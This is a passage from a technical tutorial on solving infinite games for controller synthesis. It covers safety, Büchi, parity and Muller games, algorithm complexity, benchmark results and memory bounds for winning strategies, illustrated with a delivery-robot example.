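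For "never P", the computation starts with {P}. Round 1 adds the stairs, because the environment can loosen a step, but not D, because the robot has three other moves there. The robot's winning region is the remaining set, {D, C, L, G}. This takes only one attractor computation, so safety games can also be solved in linear time.

Another way to compute the same region is to start with the set of all safe states and repeatedly remove those from which the system can't keep the next state in the set. The process stops when every remaining system state has an edge that stays in the set and every remaining environment state has only such edges.

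The system can then use any edge that stays in the region, any number of times and in any order. It can't use any other edge, because that would lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. The robot may wait, take the short way or take the long way, but not the stairs. A safety shield allows a learned policy exactly these moves.

If the pit had a ladder back to D, the robot could force a visit to G from anywhere, and "never P" would no longer be redundant. From the stairs, the worst case would be the path S P D L G, so P would have rank 3 and S rank 4. To also keep the robot out of the pit, a program can solve the safety game first, delete P and S, and search for G in the rest of the graph. Every remaining state still has an exit, so the rest is still a game graph. Di Stasio and Vardi instead build the safety condition into the predecessor operation, requiring that neither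 the current state nor the next one be unsafe.

### Coming back again and again

A Büchi game requires infinitely many visits to F. The attractor of F guarantees only one visit, and the play may be unable to return afterwards.

Suppose the robot can also deliver to two new places, H and K, both one move away from D. The only exit from K leads to H, and the only exit from H leads to the stairs. The target is now F = {G, H, K}, so D has rank 1, and a robot that always lowers the rank goes from D to H or K. It makes one or two deliveries, then has to take the stairs, where the adversary drops it into the pit.

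Thomas solves the problem with two nested iterations. The outer one shrinks the target to the states from which the system can force another visit, and the inner one is the attractor computation. In terms of the operations above,

F₀ = F, Fᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ ∩ CPre(Attr(Fᵢ)).

The extra CPre forces at least one move. Without it, every state in Fᵢ would pass the test, because the current visit would count as the next one.

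For the three delivery points the computation runs as follows:

| Round | Target so far | Attractor of the target | What drops out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | G, H, K | G, H, K, L, D, C | H, because it leads to S |
| 2 | G, K | G, K, L, D, C | K, because it leads to H |
| 3 | G | G, L, D, C | nothing |

The final target contains the states from which the system can keep returning forever, and its attractor is the winning region. The system lowers the rank relative to this target, and from a target state it chooses an edge that stays in the region. D now has rank 2 instead of 1, so the robot goes to L. This strategy needs no memory either.

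The order of the two operations in CPre(Attr(Fᵢ)) matters. Suppose G led only to a hallway, where the environment chose whether to send the robot back to G or to L. Every play from G would then return to G. But a program that computed CPre({G}) first would get only L. The attractor of L doesn't contain the hallway, because the environment can send the robot to G instead, and so it doesn't contain G either. The program would wrongly output that the robot can't revisit G and loses everywhere. Thomas's 1995 definition of a revisit has this fault if taken literally, and so does a shortcut that Di Stasio and Vardi suggest, although their main definition is correct. Finkbeiner avoids it in his lecture slides by accepting, at every step of the search, successors that are in the target or already in the set.

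### Why the environment wins the rest of a Büchi game

Thomas's 1995 paper leaves out the proof that the environment wins from the remaining states. Di Stasio and Vardi give a short proof that numbers each discarded target state by the round that removed it. In the example, H gets 1 and K gets 2.

If round k removed a state, the system could not force a return from it to the target as it stood at the start of that round. After the play visits this state, the environment can therefore keep it away from every target state that remained at that point. Any target state the play visits later must then have been removed in an earlier round. The environment can also keep the play out of the final target, because the play started outside that target's attractor. The round numbers fall with each visit and can't fall forever, so the play visits F only finitely often. After K, for example, the robot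 can still deliver at H, but after H it can't force another delivery.

The lecture notes prove by induction that the environment can also do this without memory. So in a Büchi game, as in a reachability game, each player can win from its own region with one fixed choice at each of its states.

An algorithm for Büchi games also solves games in which the system must eventually stay in a set F, listed as "finally stay in F" in Thomas's table of winning conditions. The environment wins such a game if it can force the play to visit states outside F infinitely often, which is a Büchi condition. A program can therefore solve the Büchi game for the environment, and the system wins from the remaining states.

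### The same computation as a fixed point

A fixed point of an operation on sets is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. Each of the iterations above computes one. In compact notation, μX. f(X) is the smallest fixed point of f and νX. f(X) is the largest. Applying f repeatedly until the set stops changing gives the smallest if we start with the empty set, and the largest if we start with the set of all states. This works because CPre is monotone, meaning that adding states to X never removes states from CPre(X).

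| Winning condition | Winning region |
| --- | --- |
| Reach F | μX. F ∪ CPre(X) |
| Stay in A | νX. A ∩ CPre(X) |
| F infinitely often | νY. μX. (F ∩ CPre(Y)) ∪ CPre(X) |

In the Büchi formula, Y is the current candidate for the winning region. F ∩ CPre(Y) contains the target states from which the system can stay in Y for one more move, and the inner μX computes their attractor, which becomes the next Y. For the original robot, Y starts as all six states. The inner iteration produces {G}, {G, L}, {G, L, D} and {G, L, D, C}, so the next Y excludes S and P. The second outer round returns the same four states, because G leads to D, which is still in Y.

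The notation also suits programs that store a set of states as one formula and apply CPre to the whole set at once. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) measures running time by the number of such operations. Computing a single fixed point takes at most about n operations on a graph with n states, and solving a Büchi game takes O(n²), since each of up to n outer rounds may need n inner ones.

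The nesting is unnecessary if no cycle in the game contains both target states and other states. "Deliver at least once and never fall" meets this condition once an automaton records whether the robot has delivered or fallen, because neither record is ever reset. For such games, *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* gives an algorithm that alternates between two simpler computations. One finds where the system can stay in the target forever or reach a state already known to be winning, and the other finds where it can force a visit to the enlarged winning region. The worst case is still quadratic, but no fixed point has to be computed inside another.

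Each outer round of the Büchi computation computes one attractor, so a program that handles edges one by one takes O(|Q|·|E|) time in total, as *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) records. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) improved this to O(|Q|²). The speedup is roughly the average number of exits per state, so it is large if each state leads to a thousand others and negligible on a map like the robot's, which has eleven edges for six states. A Büchi game is a parity game with only the colours 1 and 2. With more colours, the corresponding formula needs more levels of nesting.

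### The solved robot game

The two halves of the robot's requirement can now stand side by side:

| State | Rank for G | Winner of both games | Move that wins "G infinitely often" | Moves that win "never P" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 0 | robot | go back | go back |
| L | 1 | robot | go on | go on |
| D | 2 | robot | long way | wait, short way, long way |
| C | 3 | robot | the environment moves | the environment moves |
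| S | none | environment | none | none |
| P | none | environment | none | none |

The winning regions are identical, and the solutions differ only at D. A robot that follows the safety solution never falls, but it may never deliver, because it can wait at D forever or go back and forth between D and C. Checking only that the robot stays in the winning region of the Büchi game would not reveal the difference.

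The rank strategy forbids more than it has to. A robot that waits at D ten times before each delivery still wins the Büchi game, and so does one that tries the corridor a thousand times before taking the long way. Waiting is a mistake only if the robot never stops, and a list of permitted edges can't express this condition. If the list includes the wait, the robot may wait forever, but leaving the wait out excludes many winning strategies. Safety games don't have this problem, because their list of permitted edges describes the winning strategies exactly.

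## Parity games: winning without memory, and how fast

Parity games can have more than the two colours of a Büchi game, but whichever player can win, the system or the environment, still needs only one fixed choice per state. Finding those choices is harder than in a Büchi game, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always do it in polynomial time.

### From nested sets to colours

A state's exact colour follows from its place in Thomas's chain of nested sets E₁ ⊂ F₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Eₘ ⊂ Fₘ (F₀ is the empty set):

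| Where the state lies | Colour |
| --- | --- |
| in Fₖ but not in Eₖ | 2(m − k) + 2 |
| in Eₖ but not in Fₖ₋₁ | 2(m − k) + 3 |
| in none of the sets | 1 |

With m = 2, the states of E₁ get colour 5, the rest of F₁ gets 4, the rest of E₂ gets 3, the rest of F₂ gets 2, and everything else gets 1.

To see that this works, suppose the highest recurring colour is 2(m − k) + 2. Then some state of Fₖ recurs and no state of Eₖ does, because every state of Eₖ has a higher colour. The system therefore also wins under the original condition. Conversely, if some state of Fₖ recurs and no state of Eₖ does, then the highest recurring colour is 2(m − k) + 2.

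For example, the robot may be required to keep delivering and eventually stop using the stairs. Then E₁ = {S} and F₁ = {S, G}, so the stairs get colour 3, the goal gets 2 and every other state gets 1. If someone repaired the loose step, a robot that always used the stairs would deliver forever, but it would lose because its highest recurring colour would be 3.

Andrzej Mostowski introduced the chain condition in 1984, but according to Thomas it "remained rather unnoticed". In 1991 Mostowski and, independently, Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla used it to obtain strategies without memory. Emerson and Jutla called it the parity condition. Some authors let the lowest recurring colour decide the winner instead of the highest, which only changes the numbering.

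The parity condition is symmetric between the two players. Adding 1 to every colour swaps even and odd, which reverses the winner of every play. Any argument about the system therefore also holds for the environment, and the proof below relies on this.

### Why the winner needs no memory

Thomas adapts a 1993 proof by Robert McNaughton to show that the states of any finite parity game split into two regions, one for each player, from which that player wins with a strategy that depends only on the current state. The proof is by induction on the number of states.

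Let p be the highest colour in the game, and suppose it is even (if it is odd, swap the players). Pick one state q of colour p. The system wins every play that visits q infinitely often, because no higher colour exists.

Let A be the attractor of q for the system. Deleting A leaves a smaller game in which every state still has an outgoing edge. By assumption, this game splits into a region V₀, where the system wins without memory, and a region V₁, where the environment does. The environment also wins from V₁ in the full game, because the system can't leave V₁. A state from which the system could move into A would itself belong to A, and a state from which it could move into V₀ would be winning for the system in the smaller game.

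The winner elsewhere depends on what the players can do at q. Suppose first that the system can make sure the move from q doesn't lead into V₁. It then wins from all of A and V₀ with a strategy that fixes one move for each system state. In A it heads for q, at q it avoids V₁, and in V₀ it follows the strategy it already has. The environment can leave V₀ only by moving into A, which leads to another visit to q. So the play either stays in V₀ from some point on or visits q infinitely often, and the system wins in both cases.

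Now suppose that the environment can force the move from q into V₁. Let V be the environment's attractor of V₁ in the full game, so V contains q. The environment wins from everywhere in V by forcing the play into V₁ and then following its strategy there. Deleting V leaves another smaller game, which splits into U₀ and U₁ by assumption. The system wins from U₀, because the environment has no edge from there into V. The environment wins from everywhere in U₁ and V, because the system can leave U₁ only by moving into V, where it also loses.

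### The recursive algorithm

The proof is already an algorithm, but a slow one. It deletes the attractor of a single state at a time and may have to solve two smaller games at each step, so the number of steps can double with every added state. Wiesław Zielonka's version of 1998 deletes the attractor of all states of the highest colour together. The pseudocode below also includes a shortcut that van Dijk (2018), in *Oink*, a program that collects parity game solvers, takes from earlier work:

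```
solve(G):
    if G has no states: return no states for either player
    p = highest colour in G
    i = system if p is even, otherwise environment
    j = the other player
    A = attractor of the colour-p states for i
    (Wi, Wj) = solve(G without A)
    B = attractor of Wj for j, in G
    if B = Wj: return Wi ∪ A for i, and Wj for j
    (Wi, Wj) = solve(G without B)
    return Wi for i, and Wj ∪ B for j
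```

If B = Wj, then j can't force the play into Wj from any vertex outside it, so i wins from all of those vertices and the algorithm can skip the second recursive call.

Here is a small game to run it on:

| State | Who moves | Next states | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | system | v | 3 |
| v | environment | u, w | 2 |
| w | system | w, v, z | 1 |
| z | environment | z | 0 |

The highest colour is 3, at u, so i is the environment. It can force a visit to u from v, which gives A = {u, v} and leaves the game on w and z. There the highest colour is 1, at w, so i is again the environment. The attractor of w is just {w}, because z leads only to itself. Only z remains, and the system wins there because z has colour 0.

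One level up, in the game on w and z, the system has won {z}. It can force a visit to z from w, so B = {w, z}, no states remain, and the system wins from both. In the full game, the system can't force the play from v into {w, z}, because the environment can move to u instead. So B = Wj, and the environment wins from u and v. The system's strategy is to move from w to z, and the environment's is to move from v to u. The system would lose by staying at w, even though w is in its winning region.

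The first recursive call has at least one colour fewer than the original game, and the second has at least one state fewer. Solving a game with n states and d colours therefore requires solving at most about n games with d − 1 colours, so the whole computation takes roughly n^(d−1) attractor computations. For two colours that is n, as in the Büchi algorithm, and for the three colours of a GR(1) specification it is n². For a thousand states and twenty colours it is 10⁵⁷, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

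### Small progress measures

Marcin Jurdziński's small progress measures algorithm does not use attractors. Each state has a row of counters, one for each even colour. The counter for colour p records how often p occurs along the best play found so far before a higher colour occurs. If a play starts with the colours 2, 0, 2, 3, 4, 1, colour 2 has a count of 2, because the 3 ends the count, and colour 4 has a count of 1.

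A program starts with all counters at zero and repeatedly updates each state from its successors. To compute a state's counters from a successor's, it resets the counters for all colours below the state's own and, if the state's colour is even, adds one to that colour's counter. It compares the resulting rows of counters as if they were numbers, with the counter for the highest colour as the leading digit. A system state takes the largest row among its options and an environment state takes the smallest.

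Each counter's cap is the number of states of its colour. If a count exceeds the cap, some state of that colour has occurred twice with no higher colour in between, so the play contains a cycle that the system would win. The environment may still be able to leave the cycle through a higher colour, so the program carries one over to the next counter, as an odometer does, and doesn't declare a winner yet. If the leading counter overflows, the state gets the value ⊤, which means that the system wins from it.

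The four-state game has two counters, one for colour 2 and one for colour 0, each capped at 1. The row of z runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then becomes ⊤, because z leads only to itself and adds one each time. The state w can move to z, so its row becomes ⊤ too. At u, colour 3 resets both counters to 0. From v, the environment moves to u rather than w, because u gives v the row 10 and w would give it ⊤. No row changes after that, so the states with ⊤ are w and z, which agrees with the recursive algorithm.

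Even here, z needs four updates to reach an obvious result. In a game with a thousand states, a hundred in each of the colours 0 to 9, there are 101⁵ possible rows, or about 10.5 billion. A cycle of colour-0 states with no exit may have to step through all of them. Van Dijk reduces the problem by occasionally pausing the updates and using an attractor computation to find states that can no longer change.

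### Strategy improvement

A program can also start with any strategy for the system and improve it. Once the system's moves are fixed, the environment's best reply is easy to compute. Together, the two strategies determine a single path from each state, and the program assigns a value to that path. It then looks for system states where another edge leads to a better value, switches to those edges, and repeats until no switch helps. The simplex method for linear programming and policy iteration for MDPs work the same way.

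The version that van Dijk implements also lets the system end the play, which gives it a safe starting strategy. The value of a finite path is the number of times each colour occurs on it. The system compares two finite paths by the highest colour whose counts differ. It prefers the path with more occurrences of that colour if the colour is even, and the path with fewer if it is odd. An endless path that the system wins is better than any finite one. In the four-state game, one switch is enough. At w, the edge to z leads to an endless winning path, while at u, ending the play is better than moving to v.

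In practice, strategy improvement needs few rounds, and for years researchers hoped that the number of rounds was always polynomial. *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm* (Friedmann, 2009) refuted this with a family of games whose size grows only quadratically but on which the standard version takes exponentially many rounds. Friedmann and coauthors later extended the technique to the simplex method and policy iteration.

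A lower bound of this kind applies to a particular rule for choosing the switches, and a different rule might avoid it. Randomised rules have subexponential time bounds, which are better than exponential but still far from polynomial. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) tightens the bound for one randomised algorithm.

### Quasi-polynomial algorithms

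Until 2017 the best known bounds were of the form n^√n, up to constants in the exponent. That year *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan, gave a quasi-polynomial bound, in which the exponent grows with the logarithm of the input size, as in n^(log n). For 1,024 states, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, n^√n is 2³²⁰ and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. As *Favorite Theorems* (2024) notes, the result carries over to model checking for the μ-calculus, the logic of nested smallest and largest fixed points.

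The saving comes from storing less about the play. Suppose we mark visits to even-coloured states along a play so that the highest colour from each marked visit to the next is even. If there are more marked visits than even-coloured states, some marked state has been visited twice. The highest colour between those two visits is even, so the play contains a winning cycle for the system. The system wins the game if it can force a chain of marked visits this long.

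A program can detect a long chain without storing all of it. It divides the chain into stretches whose lengths are different powers of two and stores one colour for each stretch. Two stretches of equal length merge into one of double length, much like a carry in binary addition. Nine entries are enough for up to 511 even-coloured states. With d colours, each entry has at most d + 1 possible values (including "empty"), so there are at most about (d + 1)^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂(d+1)) records.

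The benefit depends on the number of colours. For a thousand states divided equally among ten colours, there are about 10 billion rows of small progress measures and at most 2.4 billion of the new records. With a hundred colours, the numbers are about 10⁵² and 10¹⁸.

Other algorithms with similar bounds followed quickly. In *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (2017), John Fearnley and colleagues turned the records into progress measures, which a program can update state by state. In *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (2017), Jurdziński and Lazić used a different encoding to reduce the memory from quasi-polynomial to nearly linear. Paweł Parys then made the recursive algorithm quasi-polynomial. His version restricts most recursive calls to winning regions of at most half the game's size, since two disjoint regions can't both be larger than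 that. Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues (2022) list further variations and improvements.

Despite their differences, these algorithms all share a limit on their worst-case speed. The possible values of a progress measure can be arranged as the leaves of a tree, with one level for each even colour. To solve every game of a given size, the tree has to contain a copy of every smaller tree that such a game could require. Such a tree is called universal, and even the smallest universal trees provably have quasi-polynomial size. An algorithm that might have to search through a whole universal tree therefore can't be polynomial in the worst case. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) applies these trees to conditions more general than parity.

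### Is there a polynomial-time algorithm?

Because memoryless strategies suffice, a list of the system's chosen edges is enough to prove that it wins from a given state. A program can delete the system's other edges and check that no cycle reachable from that state has an odd highest colour. For each odd colour p, it removes all states of higher colour and tests whether a reachable state of colour p still lies on a cycle. This takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check quickly. The environment's strategy is an equally short proof of a "no" answer, so the problem is also in coNP.

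Jurdziński showed in 1998 that the proofs can be put in a form where each answer has exactly one proof, which places the problem in the smaller classes UP and coUP. The problem is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would make NP and coNP equal. Membership in these classes doesn't give a fast way to find the proof. Van Dijk (2024), in *Reproducing parity game algorithms with Oink*, reports a common belief that a polynomial-time algorithm exists but says that none is known.

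In November 2025 one preprint claimed to have found it. van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presents an algorithm that repeatedly removes regions with a known winner and takes O(n²(n + m)) time for n states and m edges. Its correctness depends on a theorem that every region it removes really belongs to the player it is assigned to. The theorem is false. The counterexample here is not from the published literature, but it has only five states and is easy to check by hand (with the colours renumbered so that the highest decides):

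| State | Who moves | Next states | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | either (one exit) | z₁ | 4 |
| v | system | x, y | 3 |
| y | either (one exit) | v | 2 |
| z₁ | either (one exit) | z₂ | 1 |
| z₂ | either (one exit) | z₁ | 1 |

The environment wins everywhere. If the system keeps moving from v to y, the highest recurring colour is 3. If it ever moves to x, the play stays at z₁ and z₂ forever and the highest recurring colour is 1. The algorithm first classifies v as harmless to the system, because the system can force a visit to x from there, and x has a higher even colour. It later discards x, which leads only to z₁, but it doesn't reconsider v and then wrongly assigns v and y to the system.

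A small change might repair the definition, but the preprint's proof doesn't contain one. As of March 2026, the record for van der Heijden's preprint listed no revised version or journal publication.

The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, written by an unreleased model, don't appear to settle the question either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, includes the title "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games". A quasi-polynomial bound for parity games has been known since 2017, and as far as the published record goes, their status hasn't changed since. Such a bound would be new for mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over a long-run average. Fortnow (2026) warned in *Open No More*, the day after the release, that the proofs still awaited full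 verification.

A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would have a limited effect on LTL synthesis. The game graph can be doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, but the number of colours is only about 2ⁿ, so even the crude bound for the recursive algorithm is doubly exponential.

### Measured running times

van Dijk compared the main methods on 949 games: 313 from model checking, 216 from checking whether two systems behave equivalently, and 420 random ones. Each solver had 15 minutes per game, and an unsolved game counted as 30 minutes. The times below are totals in seconds:

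| Method | Model checking | Equivalence checking | Random games | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority promotion | 82 | 382 | 12 | 0 |
| Recursive algorithm | 78 | 393 | 10 | 0 |
| Strategy improvement | 231 | 2,440 | 689 | 0 |
| Small progress measures | 1,007 | 3,079 | 156,885 | 87 |
| Quasi-polynomial progress measures | 59,559 | 60,728 | 62,104 | 95 |

Priority promotion is related to the recursive algorithm. It looks for regions that one player wins unless the opponent leaves for a region of higher colour that also favours the first player. It then merges the two regions instead of solving everything below them separately.

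The method with the best worst-case bound in the table left the most games unsolved. The table includes only one quasi-polynomial algorithm, so it doesn't show that such algorithms are slow in general. Without the preprocessing, that algorithm left 35 random games unsolved, compared with 93 for small progress measures.

Implementation also makes a large difference to speed. In another test, without preprocessing, van Dijk's implementation of the recursive algorithm solved all 949 games in 566 seconds, while the one in PGSolver, an older tool, left 83 unsolved. Many papers had used PGSolver as the baseline for their new algorithms, so some of the improvements they reported may reflect a slow baseline. Van Dijk was testing his own tool, but *A technique to speed up symmetric attractor based algorithms for parity games* (2022) also describes attractor-based methods as significantly faster than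 others on standard benchmarks, although their worst-case bounds are typically worse.

The recursive algorithm does well because its first step is usually a good guess. It provisionally gives the player who benefits from the highest colour every state from which that player can force a visit to that colour. If the guess is right, one attractor computation and one smaller game are enough. The guess is wrong if the highest colour occurs at a state from which that player loses, called a distraction. In the five-state game, x is a distraction. The algorithm first gives x, v and y to the system. It then finds that the environment wins from z₁ and z₂ and can force the play there from x. The distraction therefore requires one more recursive call, which solves v and y again and gives them to the environment.

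Exponential time requires distractions at many colours, arranged so that each correction removes only a few states and exposes the next distraction. Friedmann constructed a family of such games for the recursive algorithm too, although a program that stores solved subgames can handle that family in polynomial time. Games from verification rarely seem to have this structure. In van Dijk's tests, switching off the shortcut and a related optimisation made almost no difference on the model checking and equivalence checking games, which suggests that those games triggered few unnecessary calls. On random games, switching them off raised the total time from 6 to 69 seconds.

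The benchmarks may be easy. Some polynomial-time programs that may stop without a complete answer have solved all the standard structured benchmarks. For one of these programs, a search through a few billion random games found none that it couldn't solve completely. These results are encouraging for someone who needs a controller, but they are weak evidence about the worst case.

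## Conditions on which states recur, and strategies that need memory

In a parity game, the winner can pick one move for each state and never change it. A Muller condition lists the sets of states that may recur, and the right move at a state can then depend on how the play got there. Finite memory is still enough, by the Büchi-Landweber theorem. For every game on a finite graph with a Muller condition, an algorithm can determine which player wins from each state and construct a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. Thomas proves this by converting the Muller game into a parity game on a larger graph, where the extra information becomes the strategy's memory.

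### A game that needs memory

Thomas shows with a seven-state game that some strategies need memory. The system moves at even-numbered states and the environment at odd-numbered ones. These are the moves that matter:

| State | Who moves | Next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | environment | 2 |
| 2 | system | 3 |
| 3 | environment | 4, 6 |
| 4 | system | 1, 5 |
| 5 | environment | 6 |
| 6 | system | 7 |
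| 7 | environment | 4 |

The system wins if the odd-numbered states that recur are exactly {1, 3} or exactly {1, 3, 5, 7}. Its only real decision is at state 4. If it always moves to 5, the play cycles through 5, 6, 7, 4 forever, and the system loses because only 5 and 7 recur among the odd-numbered states. If it always moves to 1, the environment can go from 3 to 6 every time, and the system loses with {1, 3, 7}. So no memoryless strategy wins.

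Remembering the last two odd-numbered states is enough. When the play reaches 4, these are 1 and 3, or 3 and 7, or 5 and 7. The system moves to 5 after 3 and 7, and to 1 in the other two cases. If the environment eventually always moves from 3 to 4, only 1 and 3 recur among the odd-numbered states. If it keeps going through 6, the system visits 5 after each detour before returning to 1, so all four odd-numbered states recur. On this graph, a single bit would also be enough. The system sets the bit when the environment moves from 3 to 6 and clears it when the system moves to 5.

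A policy without memory can also win this game almost surely, by tossing a coin at 4 to choose between 1 and 5. With probability 1 it chooses each infinitely often, so all four odd-numbered states recur whatever the environment does. It doesn't win surely, because every toss could come up 5.

### The latest appearance record

Thomas's general construction uses a latest appearance record, a data structure from work by Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington (1982). The record lists the relevant states in the order of their last visits, with the most recent at the end. When the play visits one of these states, that state moves to the end of the list, and its previous position is called the hit. In the example, only the odd-numbered states are relevant, so the record has four entries.

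Suppose the record is (5, 7, 1, 3) and the play goes on to visit 1, 3, 7, 5, 7 and 1:

| Visit | New record | Hit | Entries from the hit onwards | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 7, 3, 1) | 3 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | (5, 7, 1, 3) | 3 | 1, 3 | 4 |
| 7 | (5, 1, 3, 7) | 2 | 1, 3, 7 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, 3, 7, 5) | 1 | 1, 3, 7, 5 | 8 |
| 7 | (1, 3, 5, 7) | 3 | 5, 7 | 3 |
| 1 | (3, 5, 7, 1) | 1 | 3, 5, 7, 1 | 8 |

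The entries from the hit onwards are the relevant states the play has visited since it was last at the current state. In the fifth row, for example, the play has returned to state 7 after visiting only state 5.

Each state of the larger graph combines a state of the original game with a record and a hit. Thomas defines the chain condition on this graph using sets Eⱼ and Fⱼ. Eⱼ contains all states whose hit is smaller than j. Fⱼ contains those states and also the states whose hit is exactly j and whose record entries from the hit onwards form a winning set. In terms of colours, a state with k record entries from the hit onwards gets colour 2k if those entries form a winning set and 2k − 1 if they don't.

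To see why this works, suppose that exactly k of the n relevant states recur. Eventually every visit puts a recurring state behind the others, so the others settle in the first n − k positions. From then on, at most k entries lie from the hit onwards. The state at position n − k + 1 recurs, so the play visits it again, and at that moment the entries from the hit onwards are exactly the k recurring states. This happens infinitely often, so the highest recurring colour is 2k if the recurring set wins and 2k − 1 if it loses.

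The larger game is therefore a parity game with the same winner, and one of the players has a memoryless winning strategy. That strategy picks a move for each combination of state, record and hit. A finite automaton can play it on the original graph by updating the record and hit as the play proceeds and looking up the move, which completes the proof.

For a set W of relevant states, the automaton needs |W|! · |W| memory states, one for each pair of record and hit. In the example, this is 24 · 4 = 96. The hit is used only to determine a colour, so putting the colours on moves instead of states would reduce the number to 24.

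### How much memory the winner needs

Thomas also reports a smaller bound of 4^|W| memory states, from a doctoral thesis that Sebastian Seibert was still preparing. Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz (1997) proved a lower bound that contradicts it in *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*. For ten relevant states, Seibert's bound would be about a million memory states, against 36 million for the record with its hit.

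In one game, the environment names one of n customers each round, and the system answers with a number from 1 to n. The system wins if the highest number it gives infinitely often equals the number of customers named infinitely often. It can win by keeping a latest appearance record, which lists the customers from least to most recently named. Each round, the system counts the entries from the named customer to the end of the list, including that customer, and answers with the count. It then moves the customer to the end.

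The proof that every winning automaton needs at least n! memory states is by induction on n. If the environment stops naming customer i but keeps naming all the others, the system has to stop answering n and win the game for n − 1 customers. The automaton must therefore contain a loop of at least (n − 1)! memory states on which the environment names everyone except i and the system never answers n. If the loops for two different customers shared a memory state, the environment could alternate between the two loops forever. Every customer would then recur but the system would never answer n, so it would lose. The n loops therefore share no states, and together they contain at least n · (n − 1)! = n! states.

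This game has 2n relevant states, one for each customer and one for each answer, so Seibert's bound would be 4^(2n) = 16ⁿ. But n! exceeds this from n = 41 onwards. The bound as Thomas reported it is therefore false in general, and memory on the scale of the latest appearance record is sometimes necessary. Dziembowski and colleagues mention the conflict and cite the page in Thomas's paper. Choosing answers at random instead of using memory doesn't help here. A policy that depends only on the current customer must always answer 1 to win when a single customer recurs, so it loses when two customers recur.

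Many conditions need far less memory. Dziembowski and colleagues give the exact number for every Muller condition, meaning that this many memory states are enough in every game with the condition and that some game needs them all. They obtain it from a tree that Zielonka introduced. The root is the set of all colours, which here are simply the relevant states. Below each set are its largest subsets with the opposite verdict, so losing sets come below a winning set and winning sets below a losing one. Casares (2021), in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata*, states the calculation as a short recursion:

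- A set with nothing below it needs one memory state.
- A losing set needs the maximum of the numbers below it.
- A winning set needs the sum of the numbers below it.

The numbers below a winning set are added because the system has to keep the play from settling in any of the losing subsets. It guards against them in turn and must remember which one comes next. Below a losing set, the system has to make the play settle in one of the winning subsets. The position on the graph determines which one it aims for, so it can reuse the same memory states for all of them.

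A robot must visit ten delivery points infinitely often, so only the full set wins. Below the full set are the ten sets that omit one point, and nothing is below those. The robot needs ten memory states, enough to store which point to visit next. For Thomas's condition, the full set {1, 3, 5, 7} has four losing sets of three states below it. Two of them contain the winning set {1, 3}, which needs two memory states because {1} and {3} both lose. The other two need one each. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so some game with this condition needs six memory states, although two are enough on Thomas's graph. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) extends the upper bound to games with chance, where the same number of memory states is enough to win almost surely.

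A strategy can be simpler to implement than its number of memory states suggests. With 20 customers there are about 2.4 · 10¹⁸ possible records, but a program can store the current one as a list of 20 numbers. Dziembowski and colleagues make this precise by building strategies from small automata that run in parallel, one for each position of the record and another that updates them. A counting argument shows that some conditions have no small strategy even in this form, but giving an explicit family of such conditions would solve a major open problem in circuit complexity.

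Casares studied memory that reacts only to the colours that occur and not to the particular moves. An engineer can design such a memory once for a condition and use it on every map. Casares proved that its smallest size equals that of the smallest deterministic Rabin automaton for the condition, if acceptance is defined on transitions instead of states. Finding this size is NP-complete, while the smallest size of unrestricted memory can be computed from the tree in linear time. According to *Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022), the unrestricted size equals that of the smallest Rabin automaton that is good for games, which means the automaton may make choices as long as it can base them on the past.

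Muller conditions ignore the order of events, so for a requirement such as "not S until G" one must first combine the map with an automaton. One can also ask how much memory a strategy needs to meet the requirement on the original map. Until recently, nobody knew an algorithm that answers this for every omega-regular specification. Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ⁰₂) objectives*, showed that the problem is in NP if the specification is given as a deterministic parity automaton. They also proved that the answer is the same whether or not infinite graphs are allowed.

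### A game that no program can win

Drucker and Rabinovich (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* that Church's original problem didn't restrict the circuit to finitely many states. That restriction became customary after Büchi and Landweber. Gurevich and Harrington showed that the latest appearance record is still enough memory on an infinite graph with finitely many colours. But even a memoryless strategy on such a graph is an infinite table of moves, and there may be no program that computes it.

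Thomas gives an example based on the halting problem. The environment picks a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer program) from a numbered list. The system then chooses one of two endless paths. Neither player has any choices after that. Path A is black until the machine halts and white from then on. Path B is white until the machine halts and black from then on. The system wins if the play visits black states infinitely often.

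This is only a Büchi condition, and a program can compute any finite part of the graph. It finds the colour of the k-th state on a path by running the machine for k steps. The system also has a memoryless winning strategy, which is to take path A if the machine runs forever and path B if it halts. But no computable strategy wins the game, because a program that carried out a winning strategy would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

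Thomas describes an even harder game of this kind, which the system can win but not with any hyperarithmetical strategy. So a program couldn't compute a winning strategy even if it could look up answers to the halting problem. It still couldn't if it could also look up which programs with that ability halt, and so on for any finite number of levels.

### Games with a stack

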